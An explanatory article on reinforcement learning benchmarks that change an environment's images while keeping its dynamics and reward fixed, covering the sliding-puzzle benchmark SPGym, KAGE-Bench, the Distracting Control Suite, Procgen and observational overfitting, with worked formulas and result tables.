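# Separating visual complexity from task dynamics in reinforcement learning benchmarks

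## What does it mean to change how a task looks but not how it works?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In many experiments the environment is a video game or a simulated robot, and the agent observes only the image on the screen. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as an environment combined with an evaluation protocol, which fixes the versions of the environment the agent practises on, the versions it is tested on, and how much practice it gets.

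Some benchmarks let a designer change the images while the task stays the same. Engineers care about this because a robot that learned to sort parts under laboratory lamps may later work in daylight on a different table, and neither change alters how the parts move. Researchers can use these benchmarks to diagnose failures, because if only the images changed and the agent got worse, the problem is in how the agent handles images. Two recent examples are the Sliding Puzzles Gym (SPGym), which puts photographs on the tiles of a sliding puzzle, and KAGE-Bench, which varies the scenery and lighting of a simple jump-and-run game.

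### One puzzle, two pictures

A 3×3 sliding puzzle has eight tiles and one gap in a square frame. The player slides adjacent tiles into the gap, one at a time, to put the scrambled tiles back in order. The tiles usually carry the numbers 1 to 8, but they could instead carry pieces of a photograph that comes together when the puzzle is solved. This changes only how the puzzle looks. The same moves are legal, each tile has the same home square, and a perfect player still needs about 22 moves on average. But someone who has mastered the numbered version must study the photograph before making a sensible first move.

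The standard notation for such tasks keeps the two things apart, and it is easiest to build up one symbol at a time.

**S** is the set of latent states. A latent state consists of the facts about the simulated world that decide what happens next. In this puzzle, those facts are which tile sits in which square. They are called latent, or hidden, because the agent does not receive them directly. Eight tiles and a gap allow 9! = 362,880 arrangements, but sliding moves can reach only half of them from the solved position, so S has 181,440 members.

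**A** is the set of actions. The puzzle has four: up, down, left and right. Each slides a tile in that direction into the gap.

**P** is the dynamics, the rule that gives the next latent state from the current one and the action. In the puzzle, the rule is deterministic, and an action with no tile to move leaves the board unchanged. In games that involve chance, P gives a probability for each possible next state.

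**r** is the reward function. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for solving the puzzle and −1 for an impossible move. Every other move gets a penalty that shrinks as the tiles get closer to their correct squares, measured in rows and columns.

These four symbols describe a Markov decision process, and they would be enough for an agent that read the tile positions from a list. They don't specify whether the tiles show digits or photographs, so describing the task for an agent that works from images takes two more symbols.

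**Ω** is the set of possible observations, for example all colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, the size de Oliveira and colleagues use.

**O** is the renderer, or observation function, which turns a latent state into the image the agent receives. For the puzzle, it takes the arrangement *s* and a picture *i* and returns the image O(*s*, *i*). The same scramble appears in digits if *i* is the set of digits, or in patches of a dog if *i* is a photograph of a dog.

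The tuple (S, A, P, r, Ω, O) is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Most papers add a rule for drawing the starting position. The picture *i* is an input only to the renderer O, not to the transition function P or the reward function r, so replacing it changes how the task looks but not how it works.

One way to check whether a change affects only a task's appearance is to replay the same actions in both versions. The moves that solve one scramble of the number puzzle also solve the photograph version from the same scramble. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot hands, relies on the same property. It replays recorded hand movements under new table materials, backgrounds and lighting, and the recorded actions remain valid. If the shapes of objects or the physics change, the old recording is no longer valid and the hand must perform the task again.

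What a new picture can change is the agent's choice of moves. The rule by which an agent chooses is its policy, written π(*a* | *o*): the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. A reactive policy uses the current image alone, without memory. That suffices for the puzzle, where one clear image shows the whole board. The quality of a policy is its expected return,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

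the average, over many attempts, of the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, makes late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 22 steps ahead counts as 0.80, and one that lies 200 steps ahead as 0.13, so a policy that solves the puzzle briskly earns more than one that wanders.

### What a single score hides

Suppose an agent practises on the photograph puzzle for millions of steps and its success rate is still zero. Any of three failures could explain this. The agent may have failed to see, because its network never learned to tell one patch from another. It may distinguish the patches but have failed to explore, never reaching the solved position and so never collecting the reward for it. Or it may have failed to plan, since a good solution often moves a correctly placed tile out of the way for a while, which lowers the reward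 at first but raises it later.

Most popular benchmarks test several things at once, which makes their scores hard to interpret. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an efficient agent must generalise from its data, explore and weigh long-term consequences at the same time, and that doing well on complex benchmarks such as the Atari games takes many abilities. Scores are even harder to interpret in Procgen, a set of arcade games with computer-generated levels, because a single random seed sets both the layout and the appearance of a level. A researcher can generate more levels but not the same level in different colours. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 34 varied more than one of the starting state, the dynamics, the images and the reward, and ten varied only the images.

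Osband and colleagues propose small tasks, modeled on programmers' unit tests, that each isolate one ability and come in graded sizes. In their memory test, the agent receives one bit of information at the start and must act on it N steps later. Nothing else about the task is hard. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, did well up to N = 30 and then dropped abruptly to guessing, because it had been trained on stretches of 30 steps. Their exploration test is a grid of N rows in which only an unbroken run of moves to the right earns the large reward. Random play finds it with probability 2⁻ᴺ, about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in a million for N = 20. The agent is given its exact grid square, so a low score can't be due to trouble interpreting images.

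The puzzle can be varied in the same way. A designer can keep the photograph and enlarge the frame from 3×3 to 4×4, which raises the number of reachable arrangements from 181,440 to about 10¹³ and so mainly tests search. De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully separate search from vision, because a larger frame also gives the agent more patches to identify. Changing the photograph while keeping the frame size fixed separates them more cleanly. The designer can also remove the visual part of the task by giving the agent a list of tile positions.

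### Pictures to ignore and pictures to read

Changes to the renderer come in two kinds that place very different demands on an agent, and the notation does not distinguish them. Putting the number puzzle on a patterned tablecloth changes the image, but a player can ignore the cloth and play as before. This is nuisance variation, a visual change that an agent can ignore and still act well. KAGE-Bench, by Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), consists of changes of this sort, such as a new background behind the game's running figure. Nuisance variation can also affect the whole image. A filter that shifts every hue in the game changes every pixel, including those of the running figure, but preserves the shapes and positions that matter for the next jump.

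A new photograph on the tiles is task-bearing variation, a change in content that the agent must read to act well. An agent that ignored the picture could not tell where any tile belongs. The agent also cannot carry a fixed rule from one photograph to the next, because a blue patch may be sky that belongs in the top row of one picture and sea that belongs in the bottom row of another.

The distinction affects which methods are likely to work. If the visual variation is irrelevant to the task, it is reasonable to train an agent to respond the same way whatever the background, and a perfect solution discards information. This approach fails for the tiles because the agent needs the information it would discard. De Oliveira and colleagues make a related point about the Distracting Control Suite, an earlier benchmark that adds moving backgrounds and colour changes to simulated robots. Their main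 criticism is that an agent can safely learn to ignore these changes, so success need not show that it can interpret an unfamiliar image. The criticism is fair, but a benchmark of distractions tests a different ability, which may be more useful for a robot in changing daylight.

### Training conditions, test conditions and the gap

For any kind of visual variation, the designer has to decide which images the agent trains on and which it is tested on. In SPGym, each training run has an image pool, a fixed set of pictures, and each episode (one attempt at the puzzle) uses one of them. The size of the pool sets the visual diversity, which is the number of different images that can show the same latent state during training. With a pool of ten, for example, each arrangement of tiles can appear as ten different images.

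A test is in-distribution if it uses the kind of images that the agent met in training, and out-of-distribution if it uses images of another kind or images that the agent has never met. The usual summary of the difference is the generalisation gap,

gap = J(train) − J(test),

the policy's expected return under the training conditions minus its expected return under the test conditions. Many papers put the success rate in place of the return. An agent that solves 90 per cent of puzzles with familiar photographs and 50 per cent with new ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

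An agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere, as Kirk and colleagues note. Cherepanov and colleagues give the same warning about policies that fail in both conditions. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by test performance first and using the gap as a supplement. They still see some value in the gap, because the tasks in a benchmark seldom resemble the eventual application, and a user who needs to know in advance how an agent will behave might prefer one with a slightly lower test score and a much smaller gap. The gap is of little use unless it is reported alongside the two scores used to calculate it.

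The other common measure is sample efficiency, the number of steps of experience an agent needs to reach a set level of success. De Oliveira and colleagues set the level at 80 per cent of puzzles solved and report the average over five runs. Their main experiments stop at 10 million steps, and they record agents that never reach the level as 10 million, so that figure means "at least 10 million" and may hide large differences. Sample efficiency measures learning on the training images only, so an agent can learn quickly and still fail on a new photograph.

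### The learning algorithms, and a first comparison

Agents that work from images usually begin with a convolutional encoder, a neural network that passes small filters across the image and condenses thousands of pixel values into a shorter list of numbers that the rest of the agent uses. Most experiments on SPGym use one of three learning algorithms, and KAGE-Bench's main results come from the first.

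- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, collects fresh experience with the current policy and then improves the policy on that batch, under a "clipped" objective that removes the incentive for large changes.
- **SAC** (soft actor-critic), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, stores and reuses old experience, and seeks high reward while keeping its actions as random as it can.
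- **DreamerV3**, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns a model that predicts the results of actions and trains its policy on sequences that the model imagines.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested the algorithms on the same puzzle, once with the exact tile positions as input and once with a single photograph. The table shows how many million steps each algorithm needed to reach 80 per cent success.

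| Algorithm | 3×3, tile positions | 3×3, one photograph | 4×4, tile positions | 4×4, one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.66 | 1.75 | 12.29 | 24.46 |
| SAC | 0.67 | 0.33 | 5.09 | 8.14 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 3.68 | 2.26 |

PPO learned more slowly from a photograph than from the tile positions, as expected. But on the small puzzle, SAC and DreamerV3 learned about twice as fast from the photograph, and DreamerV3 did so on the large one too. Having to interpret an image is unlikely to make learning easier. The likelier explanation, which de Oliveira and colleagues offer, is that the comparison changed more than the input, since the agents given tile positions used plain layered networks instead of the convolutional encoder, and nobody tuned their settings. A single photograph is also a weak test of visual learning, because each tile arrangement then has exactly one image, which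 is just another code for the same state. Adding photographs to the pool avoids the problem of changing the network along with the input, because the network, dynamics and reward stay the same while the number of images per state increases.

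## How do designers keep the dynamics fixed while the images change?

Swapping the photograph on a sliding puzzle is easy because the puzzle's renderer takes a picture as an input. Most established tasks have no such input, so researchers who wanted to vary the images had to add one. The crudest way is to edit each frame after the simulator has drawn it. Later designers changed the colours, cameras and scenery of the simulated scene before the simulator drew it. KAGE-Bench goes further and makes each visual property a separate setting in a file.

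### Video behind an old game

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, edited finished frames, mainly from Atari 2600 video games, many of which show a few coloured shapes on a black screen. In each frame, their program replaced every exactly black pixel with the pixel at the same position in a frame of a driving video. The video frames were consecutive, so the street behind the game moved realistically. The game's code, which computes positions and scores, ran as before and took no input from the edited frame. In the notation introduced earlier, the picture *i* became a video frame that changes at every step, while P and r stayed the same.

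The team trained four algorithms, including PPO, on 16 games with and without the video. For a few games they added a third condition, filling the black area with random speckle that changed from frame to frame. In the four games they describe most fully, agents generally scored best on plain black, lower with speckle and lowest with video. The size of the loss varied widely. In Amidar, PPO scored nearly as well with speckle as with black but collapsed with video, while in Beamrider either addition ruined every algorithm's performance. The speckle is a useful control because it shows, at least for Amidar, that flickering pixels alone do not explain the loss.

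This method gives a designer little control. It needs a game with a black background, and the distraction is either on or off. The team also drew the training and test videos from the same set of 840. Their scores therefore show whether an agent can learn with a moving background, but not whether it would cope with new kinds of background.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the floor under simulated robots with the driving videos, and the robots' scores barely changed. When the team replaced the whole image with random noise, PPO and another algorithm still learned policies as good as before. The agents had learned joint movements that worked without any feedback from the image, known as open-loop control, so the steady scores were not evidence of robustness to the videos. The team left the robot tasks out of its proposed benchmark and recommended the pure-noise run as a test for such policies.

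Fixed dynamics make it easier to fail this way, because a sequence of moves that worked once will work again if the starting position hardly varies. KAGE-Bench has a milder form of the problem. A policy that presses right and jump at every step, regardless of the image, succeeds in 59 per cent of episodes, though the penalty for each jump keeps its return far below a trained agent's.

### Distractions with a dial

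*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) modifies the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. Its code changes the scene's colours, camera position and background just before the simulator draws a frame, and leaves the physics alone. The original suite uses constant lighting, a constant camera view and one still background, though *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) had already widened its range of graphics.

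Each kind of distraction has its own dial:

- For colour, a strength β between 0 and 1 sets how far each colour channel may move from its original value. With β = 0.1, a channel that was 0.5 starts the episode somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.
- For the camera, β sets how far the viewpoint may swing, tilt and zoom. With β = 0.2, the camera can move up to 18 degrees around the scene, and its distance can be anything from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original.
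- For the background, the dial is the number of video clips, up to 60, from which each episode draws one.

A user can keep the distraction fixed for a whole episode or let it change gradually from frame to frame. Videos play forwards and then backwards, so the background never changes abruptly.

The designers still had to judge which pixels mattered. In most tasks the floor would have hidden the video, so they made the floor partly or fully transparent. They kept it solid for the two running and walking figures because the ground is relevant to those tasks.

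The same setting can be harder for agents on one type of distraction than on another. Stone and colleagues took agents trained without distractions and increased the distractions at test time. The best agents lost half their score at 0.2 for the camera, but only at 0.6 for colour. For the background, blending in less than 10 per cent of the video halved their score.

Distractions can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. One agent, which combined the QT-Opt algorithm with randomly cropped training images, kept 84 per cent of its normal score under mild camera movement, 93 per cent under colour changes and 83 per cent with video backgrounds. If the three effects were independent, the agent would have kept about 65 per cent under all of them together, but it kept only 33 per cent. Although varying one property at a time is the right way to find out which one causes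 a failure, the separate results can badly underestimate the damage when several change at once, as they would for a real robot.

To measure how well an agent can score without useful images, the team also turned the camera away from the robot. With moving distractions at medium strength, the ordinary agents barely beat this baseline.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which is built on the same suite. Every agent trains in one unaltered scene and is tested in four kinds of altered scene. Two of these randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the robot, in an easy and a hard version. The other two use natural video, which replaces only the sky in the easy version and the entire background in the hard one. Testing is therefore always out of distribution, whereas Stone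 and colleagues let the user distort the training images too.

The difficulty levels turned out to be unevenly spaced. An agent trained with random crops averaged a return of 606 on the walking task with video in the sky, and 56 with video across the whole background. A later paper by Hansen, Su and Wang, *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021), left out the easy colour test because earlier work had solved it.

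### A benchmark that changes everything

Procgen's designers deliberately made layout and appearance change together from level to level. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) presents 16 games whose generators also choose where and when creatures appear, though every level still follows its game's rules.

They consider video backgrounds a superficial fix, because the agent still meets nearly the same situations repeatedly and can memorize a particular route. The open-loop robots support this objection, since changing the images could not reveal that an agent ignored them, whereas moving the cliffs in a level could.

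Nobody can tell from a low Procgen score whether an unfamiliar monster or an unfamiliar jump caused it. Cherepanov and colleagues make a similar complaint about RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark that covers robots, navigation and driving, because it varies layouts and the robots' bodies as well as textures, lighting and viewpoints. A fixed-dynamics benchmark is better for finding out why an agent failed, though Procgen is a better test of whether an agent can handle new situations in general.

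### Scenery that gives the answer away

A video of passing cars carries no information about the game in front of it. The scenery in many games does. In a side-scrolling game the clouds move backwards as the character runs forwards, so an agent could judge its progress from the clouds. This works until the next level has different clouds. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, devised a way to build such misleading scenery into any task, after finding that agents playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied on the on-screen timer. Their renderer for level θ is

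φ_θ(*s*) = *h*( *f*(*s*), *g*_θ(*s*) ).

The function *f* turns the latent state *s* into features that look the same on every level, such as the character and the monsters. A second function, *g*_θ, turns *s* into features whose appearance depends on the level θ, such as the clouds, and *h* combines both sets of features into one observation. The dynamics and the reward are identical on all levels. Because *g*_θ depends on *s*, its output indicates the state reliably on level θ but poorly on other levels.

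In a simple example, the state is a single number *s*, and the best action is always −*s*, which pushes the state back to zero. The observation consists of a signal entry, which is *s* on every level, and a noise entry, which is *s* on level 1 and −*s* on level 2. A linear policy multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results.

| Weight on signal | Weight on noise | Action on level 1 | Action on level 2 |
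|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −*s* | −*s* |
| −½ | −½ | −*s* | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −*s* | +*s* |

All three policies are perfect on level 1, so no amount of training there would reveal which is right. On level 2, one does nothing and another pushes the wrong way.

Song and colleagues study the same effect at a larger scale in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is a sum of squared terms. The state *s* has 100 numbers. The observation consists of a signal, W_c *s*, and noise, W_θ *s*. W_c is a fixed 100 × 100 matrix, and W_θ is a 1,000 × 100 matrix drawn at random for each level. Each matrix has columns of length 1 at right angles to one another, so WᵀW is the identity matrix and either part of the observation is enough to recover *s* exactly.

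Write the best action as *Ls*, for some matrix *L*. A policy can then give a share α of its weight to the signal and the rest to the noise:

K_α = [ α*L*W_cᵀ , (1 − α)*L*W_θᵀ ].

On the training level its action is α*Ls* + (1 − α)*Ls* = *Ls*, which is perfect for every value of α. On a new level θ′ the action is

α*Ls* + (1 − α)*L*W_θᵀW_θ′ *s*.

The vector W_θᵀW_θ′ *s* points in a direction unrelated to *s* and is typically about √(100/1,000), or 0.32, times as long. A policy with α = 0 therefore acts on the new level as if the state were a different, smaller one, and only a policy with α = 1 acts correctly on every level.

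Song and colleagues also worked out which solution training finds, in a simplified version with a single action, where the best action is −*s* and the cost is half the squared length of the state that results. They assume that the training levels have noise matrices at right angles to one another. If gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the cost, starts from zero weights and trains on *m* levels, the signal ends up with a share *m*/(*m* + 1) of the full weight. That is one half after one level and ten elevenths after ten. With *n* signal dimensions and *p* noise dimensions, the average cost on a new level comes to

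*n*/(2(*m* + 1)²) × (1 + *nm*/*p*).

For *n* = 100 and *p* = 1,000, the cost on new levels is 13.75 after training on one level and 0.83 after training on ten, compared with 50 for doing nothing and 0 for a perfect policy. The cost on the training levels is 0 in both cases. Random initial weights increase the cost on new levels, because gradient descent never corrects the weights in directions that the training observations do not reach.

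In simulations of the full problem, which runs over many steps, the gap between training and test grew roughly with the square root of the number of noise dimensions, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 would about double it. The formula for the single-action case does not reproduce this experimental trend, because in that case the cost levels off as *p* grows. Song and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds worse solutions in the many-step problem because its cost surface is less regular.

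The example is artificial because signal and noise always occupy the same entries of the observation, so a penalty on the weights that read the noise would solve the problem immediately. In a real image, the same pixels can show clouds in one frame and the character in another. The team also made a version for image-based agents, in which untrained neural networks turn the state into two halves of an 84 × 84 image, one from *f* and one from *g*_θ.

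### A game built for the purpose

Cherepanov and colleagues wrote a new game instead of altering an old one. KAGE-Env is the simulator, and KAGE-Bench is the set of tests that runs on it. The character has 500 time steps to travel 490 units across stepped ground. At each time step, the agent receives one 128 × 128-pixel colour image and can press left, right and jump in any combination. It earns reward for covering new ground and is penalised for jumping, standing still and elapsed time.

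One text file sets 93 parameters, which cover the background, the character, other figures, moving shapes, filters such as brightness and hue, lights, the terrain and the physics. The package includes 128 background pictures and 27 animated characters. The simulator can run up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, but training an agent runs at about 52,000. Speed matters because testing properties one by one takes many runs. The full benchmark has 34 comparisons, each with ten training runs of 25 million steps, for a total of 8.5 billion steps.

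Besides visual settings, the file's 93 parameters include gravity, jump force and friction, which belong to the dynamics P, and the penalty for each jump, which belongs to the reward r. The terrain group contains both visual and non-visual parameters, such as platform colour and step height. A careless edit to the file could easily lower the character's jump in a test meant to change only the images.

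The benchmark separates visuals from dynamics by pairing training and test configurations that differ only in the visual property under study. Cherepanov and colleagues write each configuration as ξ = (ξ_axis, ξ_rest), where ξ_axis is that property and ξ_rest is everything else, which the pair shares. In the terrain comparison, for example, the platforms are cyan in training and red in testing, but the step heights follow the same rule. Replaying the same actions in both configurations would confirm that the physics match.

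In one pair, the character changes from a teal circle to a pink line. Both its shape and its colour change, so the designers' statement that each pair differs in exactly one parameter is a little too strong. The comparison still separates looks from dynamics, but not shape from colour. Two other pairs each change only the shape or only the colour.

### A visual shift is a shift in behaviour

Cherepanov and colleagues support this design with a theorem. To ask what an image policy π(*a* | *o*) does in a given latent state, one has to average over the images that the renderer may draw for that state. Let O_ξ(*o* | *s*) be the probability that the renderer under settings ξ draws image *o* for state *s*. The induced state policy is

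π_ξ(*a* | *s*) = Σₒ O_ξ(*o* | *s*) π(*a* | *o*).

The theorem is that running the image policy π in the game with renderer ξ produces the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, as running π_ξ in a game where the agent reads the latent state directly. The expected returns are therefore equal, J(π; ξ) = J(π_ξ).

1. Fix a state *s*. The renderer draws image *o* with probability O_ξ(*o* | *s*), and the policy then picks action *a* with probability π(*a* | *o*), which depends on nothing but the image. Multiplying the two and adding up over all images gives π_ξ(*a* | *s*).
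2. Both games start from the same distribution of states. By step 1 the actions in any given state have the same probabilities, and the dynamics P then give the same probabilities for the next state. Repeating the argument step by step shows that whole sequences of states and actions are equally likely in both games.
3. The return depends only on that sequence, so its average is the same. This also holds for any other measure computed from the sequence, such as the distance covered or whether the character reached the goal.

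Suppose a noise filter makes some frames hard to read, and the character must jump at one exact step to clear a gap. The policy jumps with probability 0.95 if the frame is clear and 0.10 if it is not. Under light noise, 80 per cent of frames are clear, so the induced probability of jumping is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. Under heavy noise, 30 per cent are clear, and the probability is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355. On a course with three such gaps, the character finishes 47 per cent of the time under light noise and 4 per cent under heavy noise, although the game and the network's weights are the same. A moderate drop at each decision is enough to greatly reduce the final success rate, and KAGE-Bench's tests of filters and lighting show the same pattern.

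The mathematics is simple, and Cherepanov and colleagues themselves call the result "purely representational". Its practical use is in interpreting a gap. For two renderers ξ and ξ′,

J(π; ξ) − J(π; ξ′) = J(π_ξ) − J(π_ξ′).

If the pairing protocol keeps the transition function P and the reward function r the same, the drop in score after a visual change equals the difference in score between two policies in the same game. The whole drop then comes from the agent choosing different actions in the same states.

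### Where the theorem stops

Step 1 of the proof needs a reactive policy. An agent with memory chooses its action partly from earlier images, so the current state alone no longer determines its action probabilities. The PPO agents in KAGE-Bench's main experiments meet the requirement because they receive a single frame. Many other agents don't, including Hansen and Wang's, which received three consecutive frames on the control tasks, and Zhang and colleagues', which received four on the Atari games. The proof still works for these agents if we count the last few states as part of the current one, but an agent with long-term memory would need its whole history included.

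The proof also assumes that the renderer draws each image without regard to earlier ones. KAGE-Env's speckle filter meets this assumption, but its backgrounds usually don't, because by default the simulator picks one at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. When a configuration lists several backgrounds, the theorem holds for each one separately, and averaging the policy over backgrounds before applying the theorem gives wrong answers.

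Averaging a policy over images before computing its success rate can give the wrong result. Suppose a character starts at position 0 and must reach +2 in exactly two steps. Each episode shows either image A or image B throughout, with equal probability, and the policy always moves right under A and left under B. It therefore succeeds half the time. The averaged policy moves right with probability ½ in every state, so it succeeds only a quarter of the time. If the target were +10 in ten steps, the true success rate would still be one half, but the averaged policy would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Averaging can also overestimate success. If the goal were to be back at 0 after two steps, the real policy would always fail, while the averaged policy would succeed half the time.

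The correct procedure is to compute the return for each image and then average the returns, J = ½J(π_A) + ½J(π_B), as in Cherepanov and colleagues' definition of average performance. This averaging also affects how to interpret their tests with several background colours. In one series, they train on black and then test on equal shares of black and white, and so on up to five colours. A policy that always succeeded on black and never on any other colour would score 50 per cent with two colours and 20 per cent with five, even though its performance on each colour was unchanged.

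The theorem's largest restriction is that it compares what one finished policy does under two renderers and has no bearing on how hard that policy was to learn. For example, a renderer for the 3×3 sliding puzzle could turn each of the 181,440 reachable arrangements into its own fixed pattern of random speckle. The dynamics and reward would be unchanged, each image would identify its state exactly, and a list with one good move per pattern would be a perfect reactive policy. But two arrangements that differ by a single slide would have nothing visible in common, so an agent would have to learn each entry in the list separately.

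## How does difficulty grow when only the number of images grows?

De Oliveira and colleagues increased the number of photographs in the image pool from 1 to 100, kept the rest of the 3×3 puzzle the same, and measured how much training each algorithm needed.

### One run, step by step

The simulator stores the board as an array of tile numbers. For each training run, it draws a pool of *p* pictures at random from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. It cuts each episode's picture into nine numbered patches, leaves out the bottom-right patch to make the gap, and pastes the other eight onto the tiles.

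The simulator also scrambles the tiles, and swaps two of them if the result has no solution. The agent then has 1,000 steps to solve the puzzle with its four moves. After each legal move that leaves the puzzle unsolved, the reward is

r = −(1/D) Σ ( |x − x\*| + |y − y\*| ).

The sum runs over the eight tiles. Each term is the Manhattan distance from a tile's current square (x, y) to its home square (x\*, y\*), which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. The constant D keeps the penalty between 0 and −1. It is the sum of the tiles' greatest possible distances from home, which are 4 for each of the three corner tiles, 3 for each of the four edge tiles and 2 for the centre tile, for a total of 26.

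In a random arrangement the distances add up to 14 on average, which gives a reward of −0.54. Each legal move shifts one tile by one square, so it changes the penalty by exactly 1/26, or about 0.04. The agent therefore gets feedback on every move, long before it first solves a puzzle, and the feedback doesn't depend on the picture.

The reward for a solution is +1 in the conference paper, but +10 in an earlier draft and in the default settings listed on PyPI's *Sliding Puzzles Gym Environment* page. The difference matters less than it might seem because ending the penalties is worth more than either reward. With γ = 0.99, the value PPO and SAC use here, an agent that stays around an average arrangement accumulates a return of about −54. The default for `image_pool_size`, which sets *p*, needs more care because the software uses every picture in the folder if a user leaves the parameter out.

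Training stopped early once the agent was solving every puzzle, and each of the five runs had its own pool of pictures.

### From one picture to a hundred

Each cell below gives the average number of steps, in millions, that an algorithm needed to reach 80 per cent success, followed by its success rate at the end of training. Failed runs again count as 10 million steps, the training limit. A dash means the paper's appendix lists no result for that pool size.

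| Pictures in pool | PPO | SAC | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 / 100% | 0.33 / 100% | 0.42 / 100% |
| 5 | 7.80 / 86% | 0.91 / 100% | 1.23 / 100% |
| 10 | 9.73 / 47% | 1.65 / 100% | 1.44 / 100% |
| 20 | 10.00 / 12% | 4.52 / 98% | 3.96 / 100% |
| 30 | – | 9.23 / 47% | 5.84 / 99% |
| 50 | – | 10.00 / 7% | 6.62 / 87% |
| 100 | – | – | 8.18 / 29% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 2.03 million steps for SAC with ten pictures, which looks like a copying error because the appendix gives that figure for a variant of SAC.

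PPO struggled with ten pictures and failed with 20. SAC managed 20 pictures and failed with 50, while DreamerV3 still solved most puzzles with 50. Results varied a lot between runs. SAC averaged 47 per cent with 30 pictures, with an error margin of 38 points, so some runs had nearly mastered the pool while others had learned little.

Even the failing agents did better than chance. A random player visits at most about 1,000 of the 181,440 arrangements in an episode, so it would solve at most 0.6 per cent of puzzles. PPO's 12 per cent success rate with 20 pictures could mean that it reliably solved two or three pictures and never solved the others, or that it occasionally solved every picture. Success rates for each picture would show which, but the tables give only averages over the pool.

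DreamerV3's step count with 100 pictures is hard to reconcile with its final success rate of 29 per cent. An average of 8.18 million steps means that at least one of the five runs reached 80 per cent success. If only one did, it took at most 0.9 million steps, fewer than DreamerV3's average for five pictures. If two did and stayed there, the final success rate would be at least 32 per cent. Perhaps some runs reached 80 per cent and then fell back. The success rate is the safer figure to use at this pool size.

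### How much carries over from one picture to the next

If an agent had to learn each picture from scratch, the number of training steps it needed would grow in proportion to *p*. PPO came close to that, needing 7.80 million steps for five pictures, compared with 8.75 million at 1.75 million per picture. SAC needed half the proportional number of steps with ten pictures and two-thirds with 20. With 30 pictures the proportional number is about 10 million, and SAC's 9.23 million is an underestimate because it includes failed runs counted as 10 million. DreamerV3 kept more of its advantage over proportional growth and needed less than half the proportional number with 30 pictures.

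These reductions in training don't show that the agents learned a general skill for interpreting pictures. An agent needs to learn only once which action slides which tile, and that the goal is to put every tile in its correct place. With this knowledge, it would need less training on the second picture than on the first, even if it learned to recognise every patch from scratch.

De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that PPO runs out of network capacity early, that SAC benefits from its store of old experience, and that DreamerV3's world model encourages more compact representations. The experiments do not separate these explanations. The algorithms also do very different amounts of computation per step of experience. PPO uses each step four times and then discards it, while DreamerV3 replays about 32 stored steps for every new one. The longest PPO runs took about an hour and a half and DreamerV3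 runs about 20 hours, though DreamerV3 spent much of that time moving stored images in and out of memory. A ranking by steps is appropriate when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot, but it does not show which algorithm would perform best with equal computing time.

### Eighteen million images

Each picture shows the puzzle's 181,440 reachable arrangements differently, so a pool of *p* pictures contains 181,440 × *p* distinct observations:

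- 1.8 million for ten pictures
- 9.1 million for 50 pictures
- 18.1 million for 100 pictures

The number of possible observations exceeds the 10-million-step budget at 56 images, so with 100 images an agent could not see every observation even if it never saw one twice.

In preliminary runs with 10,000 to 20,000 pictures, DreamerV3 failed to learn a useful policy. With 20,000 pictures, there are 3.6 billion possible observations. An agent that keeps failing uses all 1,000 steps of each episode, so 10 million steps cover 10,000 episodes, and the agent would see each picture less than once on average. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the failure to a reward signal too sparse to guide the encoder. Since the reward arrives at every step, "sparse" must mean that the agent receives very little reward signal for any one picture.

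These counts show the scale of the problem, but they do not prove that agents memorise a good move for each complete image, which would take up to 18 million entries for 100 pictures. The results suggest that agents use a more efficient method. DreamerV3 reached 80 per cent success on ten pictures after 1.44 million steps. By then it could have seen at most 79 per cent of the 1.8 million possible observations, and in practice it saw far fewer because agents revisit arrangements. It must therefore have acted well on many images it had never seen.

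An agent could memorise less by learning where each patch belongs. A picture has eight patches besides the gap, so 100 pictures require only 800 associations of the form "this bit of fur goes top left". An agent that had learned them could handle any scramble of any picture in the pool, but this is still memorisation and would not help with a new photograph. The small number of associations casts some doubt on the idea that PPO and SAC ran out of capacity, since one layer of their encoders has 1.6 million weights. The associations may instead be hard to learn from the reward.

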